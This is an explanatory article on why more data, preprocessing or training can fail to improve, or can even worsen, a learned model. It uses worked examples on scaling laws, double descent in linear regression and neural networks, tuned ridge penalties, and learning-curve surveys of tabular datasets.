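# When more data, preprocessing or training does not improve a learned system

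## Training, held-out error and the expectation that more effort helps

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. People who build models usually expect more examples, cleaner examples and longer training to improve them, and they are mostly right. But researchers have measured many cases in which this extra effort did not help or made the model worse, in systems ranging from straight-line regression to large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Returns are called non-monotonic when performance falls, and sometimes rises again, as effort grows.

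### Fitting a model and judging it

Suppose a letting agent wants to predict a flat's monthly rent from its floor area. The agent has records of ten flats and models rent as u + v × area, where u and v are the model's parameters. Training means finding the parameter values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the ten recorded rents. A loss function measures how far off the predictions are, here using the squared difference between predicted and actual rent. For a straight line, a formula gives the best u and v directly. A neural network may have billions of parameters and no such formula, so a computer adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss a little. One complete pass over the examples is called an epoch.

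A model can have a low loss on those ten flats and still predict other rents badly. A curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass exactly through all ten points, for a training loss of zero, but swing so widely between them that it gives absurd rents for other flats. This is called overfitting, and it happens when a model fits the quirks of its examples along with the pattern. The agent needs a rent for an eleventh flat, so builders usually keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those. They use one part of this held-out data, the validation set, to make choices such as which form of model to adopt. They use another part, the test set, once at the end to report the result. They need a separate test set because the model with the lowest validation loss out of many tends to be one that happens to suit the validation flats, so its validation loss tends to understate its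 error on new ones.

Held-out loss is an estimate of risk, the model's expected loss on new examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, set out the standard definitions. Examples are pairs (x, y), here an area and a rent, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The risk of a model h with loss function ℓ is

R(h) = E[ℓ(y, h(x))],

where E stands for the average over new draws. A learning procedure A turns a training set S of n examples into a model A(S). The learning curve plots the average of R(A(S)), over all the training sets of size n that might have turned up, against n. It is monotone if it never rises. The averaging matters, because one unlucky sample of ten flats can give a worse model than a lucky sample of five. Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of loss against training steps on a fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training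 curve to keep the two apart. To estimate a learning curve, a researcher trains on random subsets of several sizes and scores each model on held-out data, ideally retuning the procedure at each size, since the best settings can depend on n.

### Bias, variance and noise

For squared loss, risk splits into three parts:

risk = bias² + variance + noise.

A model fitted to different samples of flats can predict different rents for the same floor area. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true average rent for flats of that size. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in rent among flats of the same size, which no model based only on floor area can remove.

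Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let rents in the city have a standard deviation of 200 euros, hence a variance of 40,000. Let floor area account for 30,000 of that, along a straight line, while things the agent never recorded account for the other 10,000. A crude model that ignores area and always predicts the mean of the n recorded rents then has a risk of

30,000 + 10,000 + 40,000/n,

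with the squared bias first, the noise second and the variance last. At ten flats the risk is 44,000, at a hundred it is 40,400, and no number of flats will bring it below 40,000. The straight line has no bias here, and its risk is roughly 10,000 + 20,000/n once n is fairly large. The ten-parameter curve has no bias either, since a straight line is a special case of it, but its variance is about five times the line's in large samples and far greater than that when n is close to ten.

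Regularisation is any method that constrains a flexible model, usually accepting some bias in return for less variance. A common form adds a penalty to the training loss, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, so that a larger λ gives a smoother curve. Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. Because longer training can raise the validation loss, the builder checks it every few epochs, stops when it begins to rise, and keeps the parameters from the best check. This works because small steps tend to fit the broad trend first and the quirks of single examples later.

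### Kinds of effort, kinds of return

More data, more preprocessing and more optimisation affect error in different ways. Extra examples from the same distribution normally reduce variance but not bias or noise. Preprocessing, which covers everything done to data before training, such as scaling, filling in missing values, rebalancing, removing duplicates and filtering, changes the distribution of the training examples. This helps if it removes errors but hurts if it removes something the model will meet in use. More optimisation, whether through extra epochs or a harder search for parameters that score well, lowers the quantity the builder has chosen to measure, but it lowers risk (the expected loss on new data) only while the two move together.

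Further additions of data, preprocessing or training can reduce risk by smaller amounts, leave it unchanged, or increase it. Whether a small gain counts as no gain depends partly on the chosen tolerance, and distinguishing it from luck takes a statistical test. The judgment also depends partly on how the results are plotted. Viering and Loog point out that a linear axis for training set size n can hide small but real gains that a logarithmic axis makes visible.

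### Where the expectation of steady gains comes from

The oldest reason to expect more data to help comes from averaging. The mean of n independent measurements with standard deviation σ differs from the true mean by about σ/√n. With the rents above, four flats give an error of about 100 euros, sixteen give 50 and sixty-four give 25. Quadrupling the data halves the error, and adding data never raises it. Fitting a model is often an elaborate form of averaging, so classical theory predicts that error falls in proportion to n^(-1/2) or n^(-1).

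On most measured learning curves, error falls as training examples are added, according to the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022). Most curves are also convex, meaning that each further example helps less than the one before. Exceptions occur most often in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

The expectation took its modern form from scaling studies. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step, and looked for the best model size as they went. In every domain the error followed a power law over a long stretch. With a constant added for the error that data cannot remove, the learning curve is

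L(n) = a + b·n^(-c).

Here a is the floor, b scales the part that more data can reduce, and c is the steepness. The crude rent model follows this law exactly, with a = b = 40,000 and c = 1. The networks improved much more slowly, with c mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper.

Each doubling of n multiplies the reducible part by 2^(-c). The Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted language-model loss to model size and training data, and put the data exponent, c, at 0.28. *Predict before you train* (2026) cites that figure and reports a much smaller exponent, 0.059, for models of particle collisions. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads and predicts. With c = 0.28, a floor of 2, and a reducible part of 1 at a billion tokens, doubling the data to 2 billion tokens lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.82. The fifth doubling,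 from 16 to 32 billion, lowers it from 2.46 to 2.38. That doubling adds sixteen times as many tokens as the first but lowers the loss less than half as much, so the average reduction per added token is about a thirty-fifth of what it was in the first doubling.

| Setting | Exponent c | Reducible part removed by one doubling | Data needed to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a simple average | 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
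| Image classification (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.35 | 22% | 7 times |
| Language models (Chinchilla) | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Early word-level language models (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | 4% | about 39,000 times |

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why language is so slow to learn. It starts from the observation that a model can use a word k places back only if the correlation between words at that distance stands out from sampling noise. With P tokens of training text, the noise falls as 1/√P, just as it does for a mean. Correlations fade with distance as k^(-β), so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The remaining uncertainty about the next word falls with usable context as k^(-γ), and therefore with training data as P^(-c), where c = γ/(2β). Both β and γ can be measured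 from the text itself. The predicted slopes matched those of small language models trained on two collections, one of children's-style stories and one of Wikipedia articles. This is good support for the mechanism, though at a scale far below that of commercial systems.

Builders rely heavily on such curves when deciding what to buy, but the curves should be used with some caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The floor, which is the constant term in the fit, is also hard to estimate. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models of different sizes, omitting this constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two, enough to make a long extrapolation unreliable.

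Model size also limits how much more data can help. In the usual two-part formula for error, one term shrinks as the model grows and the other shrinks as the data grow. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) says that further data yield negligible returns once the model-size term dominates. Hestness and colleagues found this in speech recognition, where a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

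### A learning curve that went flat

A recent contest to predict births is a clear case in which more effort did not help. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used the national registers, with data on about 4 million people for training and more than a million held out. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted. A perfect score is 1, and the best register model, an ensemble of decision trees, reached 0.59.

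The organisers then retrained that model on random subsets of the 4 million and scored every version on the same held-out people. Trained on a subset the size of a survey sample, it scored 0.50. Gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Other kinds of effort did no better. The winning team found no meaningful gain from tuning, and neither adding variables from rival entries nor combining the models' predictions helped. A neural network pre-trained on some 19 million life histories scored 0.57, as did an entry built around a large language model.

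Chance explains part of this. The organisers simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure as random events and estimated that these alone would cap F1 on the register data at between 0.88 and 0.96. The curve flattened far below that cap, which suggests that the registers lacked information that adding more people could not supply. A parallel survey had asked respondents whether and when they hoped to have a child. The best survey model, with fewer than a thousand respondents in its original training set, scored 0.76, and 0.65 without the questions about intentions. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, and with the rates matched the score was 0.63 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.69). Even so, a few thousand survey answers about intentions did at least as well as millions of register records without them. Similarly, the agent in the rent example cannot reduce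 the noise left by an unrecorded feature by adding more flats.

Data that does not improve a model on one measure may still be useful on another. When the organisers fed the register model's predictions into the survey model, using only variables that both sources shared, register samples of up to 500,000 people did not improve the results, but the full 4 million raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.65. The survey's held-out set had only 395 people, so such a small difference is weak evidence, but it is a reason to keep the register data.

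Adding data can also stop reducing error when the new examples repeat information the training set already contains. In *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials*, Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict electron density at points inside simulated materials. They could discard 90% of the points without losing accuracy in any of four materials if they kept a mix of easy and hard cases, but could safely remove only up to 40–80% at random. When they discarded 99%, errors rose, though energies computed from the predictions stayed within the usual tolerance for three of the four materials. This is probably because nearby atoms largely determine the density, so many points carry nearly the same information.

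How much of a dataset is redundant depends on the accuracy needed. In *Atoms that Matter*, Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026) trained models on less than 1% of OMat24, the largest materials dataset. Their average error in formation energy came close to that of a model trained on all of it, at 63 to 74 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom against 56. Yet on the atoms where the full model was most accurate, the typical force errors of the models trained on less data were about twice as large. The fraction needed also depends on the dataset's starting size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Training Data Generation Strategies* (2026), a random 15–25% of two large collections was enough, while a small collection of computationally demanding calculations needed about 77%.

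All these curves fell or stayed level. The argument from averages implies no more than that, and it holds only under certain conditions. New examples must come from the distribution on which the model will be judged, and they must add information that the earlier ones lacked. The fitting procedure must average errors out rather than magnify them. Even ordinary linear regression fails to do this at certain sample sizes, where extra examples raise its expected error. Finally, the quantity that training lowers must track the one the builder cares about.

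## Linear regression: how extra samples can raise the error

Linear regression stops averaging out errors when the model has about as many parameters as training examples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) isolated the effect in a setting simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose the letting agent records d features of each flat, such as its age and its distance from the station, instead of floor area alone. In the idealised version, the features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is

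y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². The agent does not know the true parameters β and estimates them from n examples by least squares, with no penalty. The sum of their squares, ‖β‖², is also the variance in y that the features account for.

If there are more examples than features, a single estimate β̂ minimises the squared error, and it usually has a small error on every example. If there are fewer examples than features, infinitely many estimates fit the examples exactly, as infinitely many planes pass through two points. The procedure then picks the estimate whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero.

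Excess risk is the part of the risk that remains after subtracting the noise. Here it equals ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact risk for any finite n and d. When the model uses all the relevant features, the expected excess risk is

- (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1) for n below d − 1,
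- σ²d/(n − d − 1) for n above d + 1.

The expected error is infinite when n is within 1 of d. Any particular dataset of that size still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough that the average diverges.

Nakkiran's example has d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the features account for a hundred times as much variance as the noise.

| Examples n | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess risk |
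|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 998 | 0.002 | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The error falls over roughly the first 900 examples, then rises more than fiftyfold before falling again. Between 990 and 1,010 examples, the model does worse than one that always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 1. An agent with 900 examples needs at least 1,054 to do better, so collecting only 100 more would raise the error. Nakkiran's simulations of the regression, averaged over 50 trials, closely matched a large-d approximation of these formulas.

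This rise and fall is called peaking, or sample-wise double descent. The interpolation threshold is the point where the model can only just fit its training data exactly, which here is n = d.

### Why fitting the noise costs most near the threshold

When n is below d, the examples span only n directions of the d-dimensional feature space and carry no information about the other d − n. The minimum-norm solution sets the estimate to zero in those other directions. Because the directions are random, the estimate misses an average share 1 − n/d of ‖β‖², which shrinks steadily as n grows.

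The second term comes from the noise. To pass exactly through an example, the fit must reproduce its noise as well as its signal. To fit that noise, β̂ must move along the part of the example's features that the other n − 1 examples do not already cover, since any other movement would stop β̂ from fitting those examples exactly. If this leftover part has length r and the noise is e, then β̂ must move by e/r, which adds e²/r² to the squared distance from the truth. The leftover part lies in d − n + 1 directions, so r² averages d − n + 1, which is 501 at n = 500 but only 11 at n = 990. The average of 1/r² is 1/(d − n − 1), and summing over n examples gives σ²n/(d − n − 1).

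So a new example near the threshold is mostly a mixture of earlier ones plus a small new component, and the fit divides the noise by the size of that component. For example, with two features and true parameters (1, 0), the first example has features (1, 0) and outcome 1.1, including noise of 0.1. The minimum-norm estimate is (1.1, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The second example has features (1, 0.1) and outcome 0.9, including noise of −0.1. Fitting both exactly requires the estimate (1.1, −2), which raises the squared error to 4.01. A third example with features (0, 1) and outcome 0.1 makes an exact fit impossible. Least squares then gives about (0.996, 0.090), and the squared error drops to 0.008.

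Above the threshold, this compromise is ordinary averaging, and for n much larger than d the excess risk is close to σ²d/n, the classical 1/n rate. Below the threshold, squared bias falls from 0.01 at 900 examples to 0.0001 at 990, while variance rises from about 0.18 to 1.11. Extra examples normally reduce variance, but here each one adds noise that the fit must reproduce and leaves fewer spare parameters for doing so.

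There is no peak when σ = 0 and the model includes every relevant feature. The general formula of Belkin and colleagues adds the squared parameters of any omitted features to σ², so those features act as noise. If the agent's records omit something that affects the outcome, the error therefore peaks even when every measurement is accurate.

People rediscovered this behaviour several times. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found the peak in learning curves of minimum-norm classifiers on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical account a year later, and Duin showed in 2000 that error on real data could also peak as the number of features grew. Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at n = d by adding features made of random numbers, which moved it away from the threshold. The phrase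 "double descent" became popular only around 2019, mostly for curves that plot error against model size. Support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between classes, showed no peak in the experiments and theory cited in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022). The survey also separates peaking from dipping, where error rises with more data and never recovers.

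### Deep networks

A neural network's interpolation threshold depends on how it is trained as well as on its number of parameters. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error on average:

EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples] ≤ ε }.

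"Deep Double Descent" sets ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. For the linear fit above, the effective model complexity is d. Training a network for longer raises its effective model complexity. Wrong labels lower it, because a network needs more capacity to memorise arbitrary answers than to learn a pattern.

"Deep Double Descent" hypothesizes that increasing a training procedure's effective complexity lowers test error when that complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples, n, but can raise test error when the two are about equal. The paper calls this hypothesis informal because it has no principled way to choose the training-error threshold ε or to predict how wide the range is where test error can rise.

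Nakkiran and colleagues tested image classifiers of many widths, often replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network called ResNet18 showed only a plateau in test error around the threshold with the original labels, but a peak when wrong labels were added. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a peak appeared without added noise. They regard label noise as a stand-in for anything the model cannot represent. If a complicated but fixed rule had scrambled the labels, a network unable to learn the rule would face the same problem as with random ones. In the linear formula, omitted features act as noise in the same way.

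In this account, adding data lowers the error curve overall and moves its peak towards larger models, because a bigger dataset takes a bigger model to fit. For some mid-sized image classifiers, these effects cancelled out, and four times as many images brought no improvement when training ran to completion.

In translation, the second effect was sometimes larger. The same researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English from either 4,000 or 18,000 samples, with no added label noise. For a range of model sizes, training on the larger set gave a higher test loss. Those models had more capacity than they needed to fit the smaller set but could only just fit the larger one. Both sets were small parts of a collection of about 160,000 sentences, so the result shows that more data can hurt a modern architecture, but not that it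 often does.

Averaging several networks can test whether the cause is the same as in regression. If networks near the threshold make large errors because each has fitted noise in its own arbitrary way, their errors should differ, and averaging should cancel many of them. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a vote among five networks helped most near the threshold.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, so the best possible prediction was 10% for each class, with a loss of about 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they made confident predictions about random labels. Averaging predictions over many parameter settings, sampled by a noisy form of training that approximates Bayesian inference, gave a loss of 2.30.

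That sampling method also penalises large parameters, so averaging may not account for all of the improvement. Ordinary networks give a cleaner but weaker result. With 20% of labels replaced, averaging at least 32 networks removed the rise in error between two neighbouring widths near the peak, but averaging 16 networks did not remove it when all labels were random. These experiments varied network width rather than the amount of data, but they support the explanation that the peak comes from relying on a single, fragile exact fit.

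### What a tuned penalty can and cannot guarantee

People rarely train models without regularisation, and the right amount of it might remove the peak. Loog and colleagues note that Vallet's group had already shown in 1989 that some regularisation helps. If the right amount does remove the peak, then peaking results more from poor tuning than from the data.

Ridge regression is least squares with the λ penalty on squared parameters. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, in the setting of the worked example, adding a training example never makes the best-tuned ridge fit worse on average. This holds for every n, d and true β. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/‖β‖², which does not depend on n and equals 10 in the worked example.

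The proof splits the error over d perpendicular directions. Let sᵢ² be the total squared spread of the training examples along direction i, which is zero if they do not reach that direction at all. With the best penalty,

excess risk = E[ Σᵢ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ) ].

An added example never reduces any of the sᵢ, once they are sorted by size, so no term in the sum can grow.

Without a penalty, the fit leaves the parameter at zero in any direction the examples do not reach, which adds ‖β‖²/d to the error on average, or 0.001 in the example. An extra example can give that direction a tiny spread, and the added error then becomes σ²/sᵢ², which may be enormous. With the best penalty, the added error is σ²/λ, also 0.001, when the spread is zero, and it can only fall as the spread grows. In a large-d approximation, the excess risk of the tuned fit is about 0.15 at 900 examples, 0.10 at 990, 0.09 at 1,010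 and 0.06 at 1,100. It no longer peaks, and it is lower than without a penalty at all four sizes.

The theorem resolves the objection only if the penalty is right. The best λ depends on the noise and the true parameters, which the agent does not know, so in practice people choose the λ with the lowest error on validation data. A penalty that is too small leaves part of the peak in place. With λ = 0.1, a hundredth of the best value, the same approximation gives an excess risk of 0.19 for 900 examples and 0.50 for 1,000. If the penalty is too large, the risk is higher than it needs to be, but Nakkiran and colleagues proved that it still never rises with n.

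The proof also assumes that the features are independent and equally spread, that the true relation is linear, and that the noise is the same everywhere. The guarantee can fail without these assumptions, as the same paper shows with a two-feature counterexample. In 98% of cases the first feature is 1, the second is 0 and the outcome is exactly 1. In the other 2% the first feature is 0, the second is 1 and the outcome is +20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty for each sample size, the risk is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. Noise that no model can remove accounts for 8 of this, so the excess risk rises by about 14%. A light penalty works better for the clean feature and a heavy one for the noisy feature, but the same λ applies to both. A second example makes it more likely that the training data include the noisy feature.

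This case is contrived and uses a tiny sample, and later work suggests that such failures are not typical of large problems. The 2020 paper conjectured that tuned ridge regression also never gets worse when the features are normally distributed but correlated or unequal in spread. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, showed this for much more general data, under a mild condition on signal strength, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. They also showed that fitting many random subsets without a penalty and averaging the results is equivalent to using a suitable ridge penalty. Training each model on less data can therefore remedy peaking, as long as the results are averaged.

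Tuning is harder when features have unequal variance. In one simulation in the 2020 paper, 15 features had ten times the variance of another 15. Without a penalty, error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. A tuned penalty removed both peaks, but the best λ changed with n, so error might not fall steadily if someone tuned λ on a small dataset and kept it as the data grew. Mixing data from different sources can also cause several peaks. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives them for linear models with noiseless labels, purely from differences between the sources in how features vary together.

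Similar guarantees exist for a model that meets a different distribution in use, but the penalty must be tuned for that distribution. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that with such tuning, in the same kind of large-sample limit, the risk never rises with more training data, and that it can rise if the penalty is poorly chosen. An agent who has no flats from the new city to validate on cannot easily choose the right penalty.

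Early stopping also limits the peak, because gradient descent is slow to fit directions in which the data vary very little. In the translation experiments, stopping each model at its best point removed the harm from extra samples, and 18,000 samples gave better results than 4,000 at every model size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no setting in which more data hurt with this kind of early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it could not happen. The related peak in error as model size grows remained for one family of networks on CIFAR-100 even with early stopping.

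Stopping training as soon as validation error rises can miss a better model. In some runs with noisy labels, error rose during training and then fell again, ending below its first minimum.

### Whether the peak appears in current practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case with little relevance to real applications. They note that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or image transformers, and suggest that ordinary regularisation may be why. Another likely reason is that large language models usually train on far more text than they could memorise, so n stays well above their effective complexity.

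Their argument is mainly about model size, and the peak's absence from published scaling studies is weaker evidence about small datasets, where a model may reach the threshold. Recent experiments on such datasets found that the threshold still matters, but that error can stay high beyond it instead of falling again. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained small language models for up to 50 epochs on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. After about 21 epochs of training, models above a certain size had higher test loss, and making them larger still produced no pronounced second descent. Weight decay, a form of ridge penalty, did not prevent this rise at the one strength they used, but stopping each model at its best epoch did. The result comes from one tiny dataset and may not hold for language models in general, but it suggests that using a larger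 model may not solve the problem.

In diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, the second descent may be of little use. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. Training uses each photograph many times, say m, with different noise each time. In their simplified mathematical model, test loss begins to rise when the number of parameters is on the order of n, the number of training photographs, but peaks only when it is on the order of n × m. Since m is often in the thousands, the peak lies at very large sizes, and practical models fall in the range where loss is still rising. Past the peak, the loss settles above its earlier minimum, because the network approaches an exact solution that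 reproduces its training images. Early stopping removed both the peak and the high plateau in the experiments, and a ridge penalty did so in the theory. Large models with the right regularisation did better than unregularised models of any size.

The objection is therefore largely right about well-tuned systems. In the translation experiments, tuning removed the harm from extra data, and the theorems explain why it should in linear regression. The theory is less complete for deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously understood in linear regression and related models, but more complex in nonlinear deep networks.

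Adding data can still raise the error for anyone who doesn't retune the procedure or who fits without a penalty. Unpenalised least squares is still a common default for tabular data, and a large collection of measured learning curves gives some idea of how often error peaks appear in this setting.

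## Learning curves on 265 tabular datasets

Error peaks in linear regression and some neural networks show that extra data can hurt, but not how often it does. Loog and Viering (2022) noted that many practitioners dismissed such rises in error as a feature of artificial problems, though nobody had yet shown this. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) looked for them in learning curves from 265 real tabular datasets. In a curated subset of the database, about one error curve in nine rose by a statistically significant amount.

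### Measuring a rise in error

The tables come from OpenML, a public repository, and each has a classification task, which is to predict a row's class from its other columns. Yan and colleagues ran 28 learning procedures, or learners, at default settings, most of them from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Their main results cover 72 of the datasets, a subset whose compilers had left out tasks that were too easy.

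Training sets began at 16 rows and grew by about 9% at a time, which gives eight sizes per doubling. At each size, Yan and colleagues trained every learner on 25 different random splits of the data and averaged the error rates on validation data. They then took the largest rise between any two sizes. If C(n) is the average error with n training rows, this violation is

ε = max(0, max [C(n_j) − C(n_i)]), over all pairs of sizes with n_i < n_j.

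For errors of 20%, 14%, 17% and 12% at four increasing sizes, ε is 3 percentage points, the rise from 14% to 17%.

Almost every measured curve goes up somewhere by chance, so a rise counted only if it passed a paired t-test comparing the two sizes split by split. Picking the largest of many rises makes a chance finding more likely, so a Bonferroni correction divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs of sizes. A curve from 16 to 1,024 rows has 49 sizes and 1,176 pairs, so the p-value had to be below about 0.00004. A threshold this strict probably misses some real rises, but the 25 splits reuse the same rows, so they are less independent than a t-test assumes.

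A curve counted as peaking if its error rose significantly and later fell significantly. It counted as dipping if the error at the largest training set size was significantly above an earlier minimum. Some curves counted as dipping may be peaking curves whose error would fall again if the table had more rows.

### A few learners account for most of the rises

Without feature scaling, 11.1% of the curves on the 72 datasets were non-monotone, 4.4% peaked and 7.1% dipped. In the worst case the test could wrongly flag 5% of curves, so the 4.4% for peaking is weak evidence on its own. The differences between learners are more convincing. The table gives the share of the 72 datasets on which each learner's curve had the stated shape. The last two columns repeat the first measure after two kinds of scaling.

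| Learner | Non-monotone | Peaking | Dipping | Non-monotone, min-max scaling | Non-monotone, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest centroid | 4.2% | 0% | 5.6% | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 18.1% | 13.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 16.7% |
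| Neural network | 18.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.1% | 2.8% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1% | 37.5% | 1.4% | 43.1% | 44.4% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 61.1% | 2.8% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 44.4% |

Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, hardly ever got worse with more data, but Yan and colleagues report severe dipping for them on a dataset of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi.

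Linear discriminant analysis separates classes with a flat boundary, using their means and a shared estimate of how the features vary together. It is closely related to least squares, and its error peaked where the number of training rows roughly equalled the number of features, as the theory of peaking predicts. Peaks probably occur on more than the 37.5% of datasets where they were observed, because about 15% of the datasets have fewer than 16 features, and a peak there would fall below the smallest training set.

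The sigmoid support vector machine, which compares rows using an S-shaped function, rarely peaked but dipped on more than half of the datasets. Together with linear discriminant analysis and its quadratic variant, it accounts for 58% of the non-monotone curves. For the other 20 learners in the count, an average of about 5% of curves are non-monotone, no more than false alarms could produce in the worst case.

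Yan and colleagues say they excluded the quadratic variant because some of its curves were not reproducible. But their overall percentages match those for individual learners only if that variant is included. Without it, about 9.6% of curves are non-monotone, 4.0% peak and 6.1% dip.

These results are less reassuring than those from the first version of the database, LCDB 1.0, released in 2022. Its builders concluded that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved". LCDB 1.0 covered 20 learners at sizes from 16 to 32,768 rows, with 5 to 125 repeats per size according to *Delegated Classification* (2023), which drew on it. It had only two sizes per doubling, so a narrow peak could fall between them. Its builders also compared only neighbouring sizes, which can miss a slow rise. When Yan and colleagues applied their test to the old curves, they found 5.1% non-monotone,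 barely above the test's worst-case false-alarm rate. The two conclusions can both be right, because nearly nine in ten of the new curves show no significant rise either, though that average is a poor guide for someone using discriminant analysis.

The version that Yan and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference adds four newer learners. In that version, 9.9% of the curves are non-monotone, 5.0% show peaking and 6.1% show dipping. Three of the new learners had no non-monotone curves on the 72 datasets without scaling: CatBoost (boosted trees), RealMLP (a neural network) and TabPFN v2 (a pre-trained model for small tables). The comparison may favor RealMLP and TabPFN v2, because their designers had used some of the database's tables during development. The fourth, a neural network called TabNet, had non-monotone curves on 11% of the datasets. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default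 settings suit only large datasets.

### How error can rise and never recover

With enough data, a learner recovers from peaking but not from dipping. Loog and Duin introduced the concept of dipping in 2012, and the nearest-centroid classifier illustrates it. It averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new case to the class with the closer average.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and one feature. The feature is always 0 for class A. For class B, it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1.

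With one training example per class, the example from B is at −1 nine times out of ten. The boundary then lies at −0.5, and the only mistakes are B's cases at 10, which are closer to 0 than to −1. They make up a tenth of half the population, so the error is 5%. One time in ten, the example from B is at 10. The boundary then lies at 5, and the classifier gets all of B's cases at −1 wrong, for an error of 45%. The expected error is

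0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%.

With unlimited data, B's average settles at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. The boundary is then at 0.05, so B's cases at −1 fall on A's side and the error is 45%. At sizes in between, the error is 5% if B's average happens to be below 0 and 45% if it is above.

| Examples per class | Chance that B's average is above 0 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 13% |
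| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 12 | 34% | 19% |
| 100 | 55% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 39% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

The error drops between ten and twelve examples because a single case with a value of 10 can pull the average of ten examples above 0, but not the average of twelve. The error never gets back to 9%.

More data gives a better estimate of B's average, but that average is a poor guide to where the boundary should be. Loog and Viering give two conditions as essential for dipping, and both hold here. First, the model cannot express the best rule, which would need one boundary on each side of A. Second, training optimises something other than the measure used to judge the result. This mismatch is common because error rates are hard to minimise directly, so most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute. Loog and Viering cite an extreme case in which every linear classifier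 that minimises a convex substitute ends up with an error close to 100% given unlimited data.

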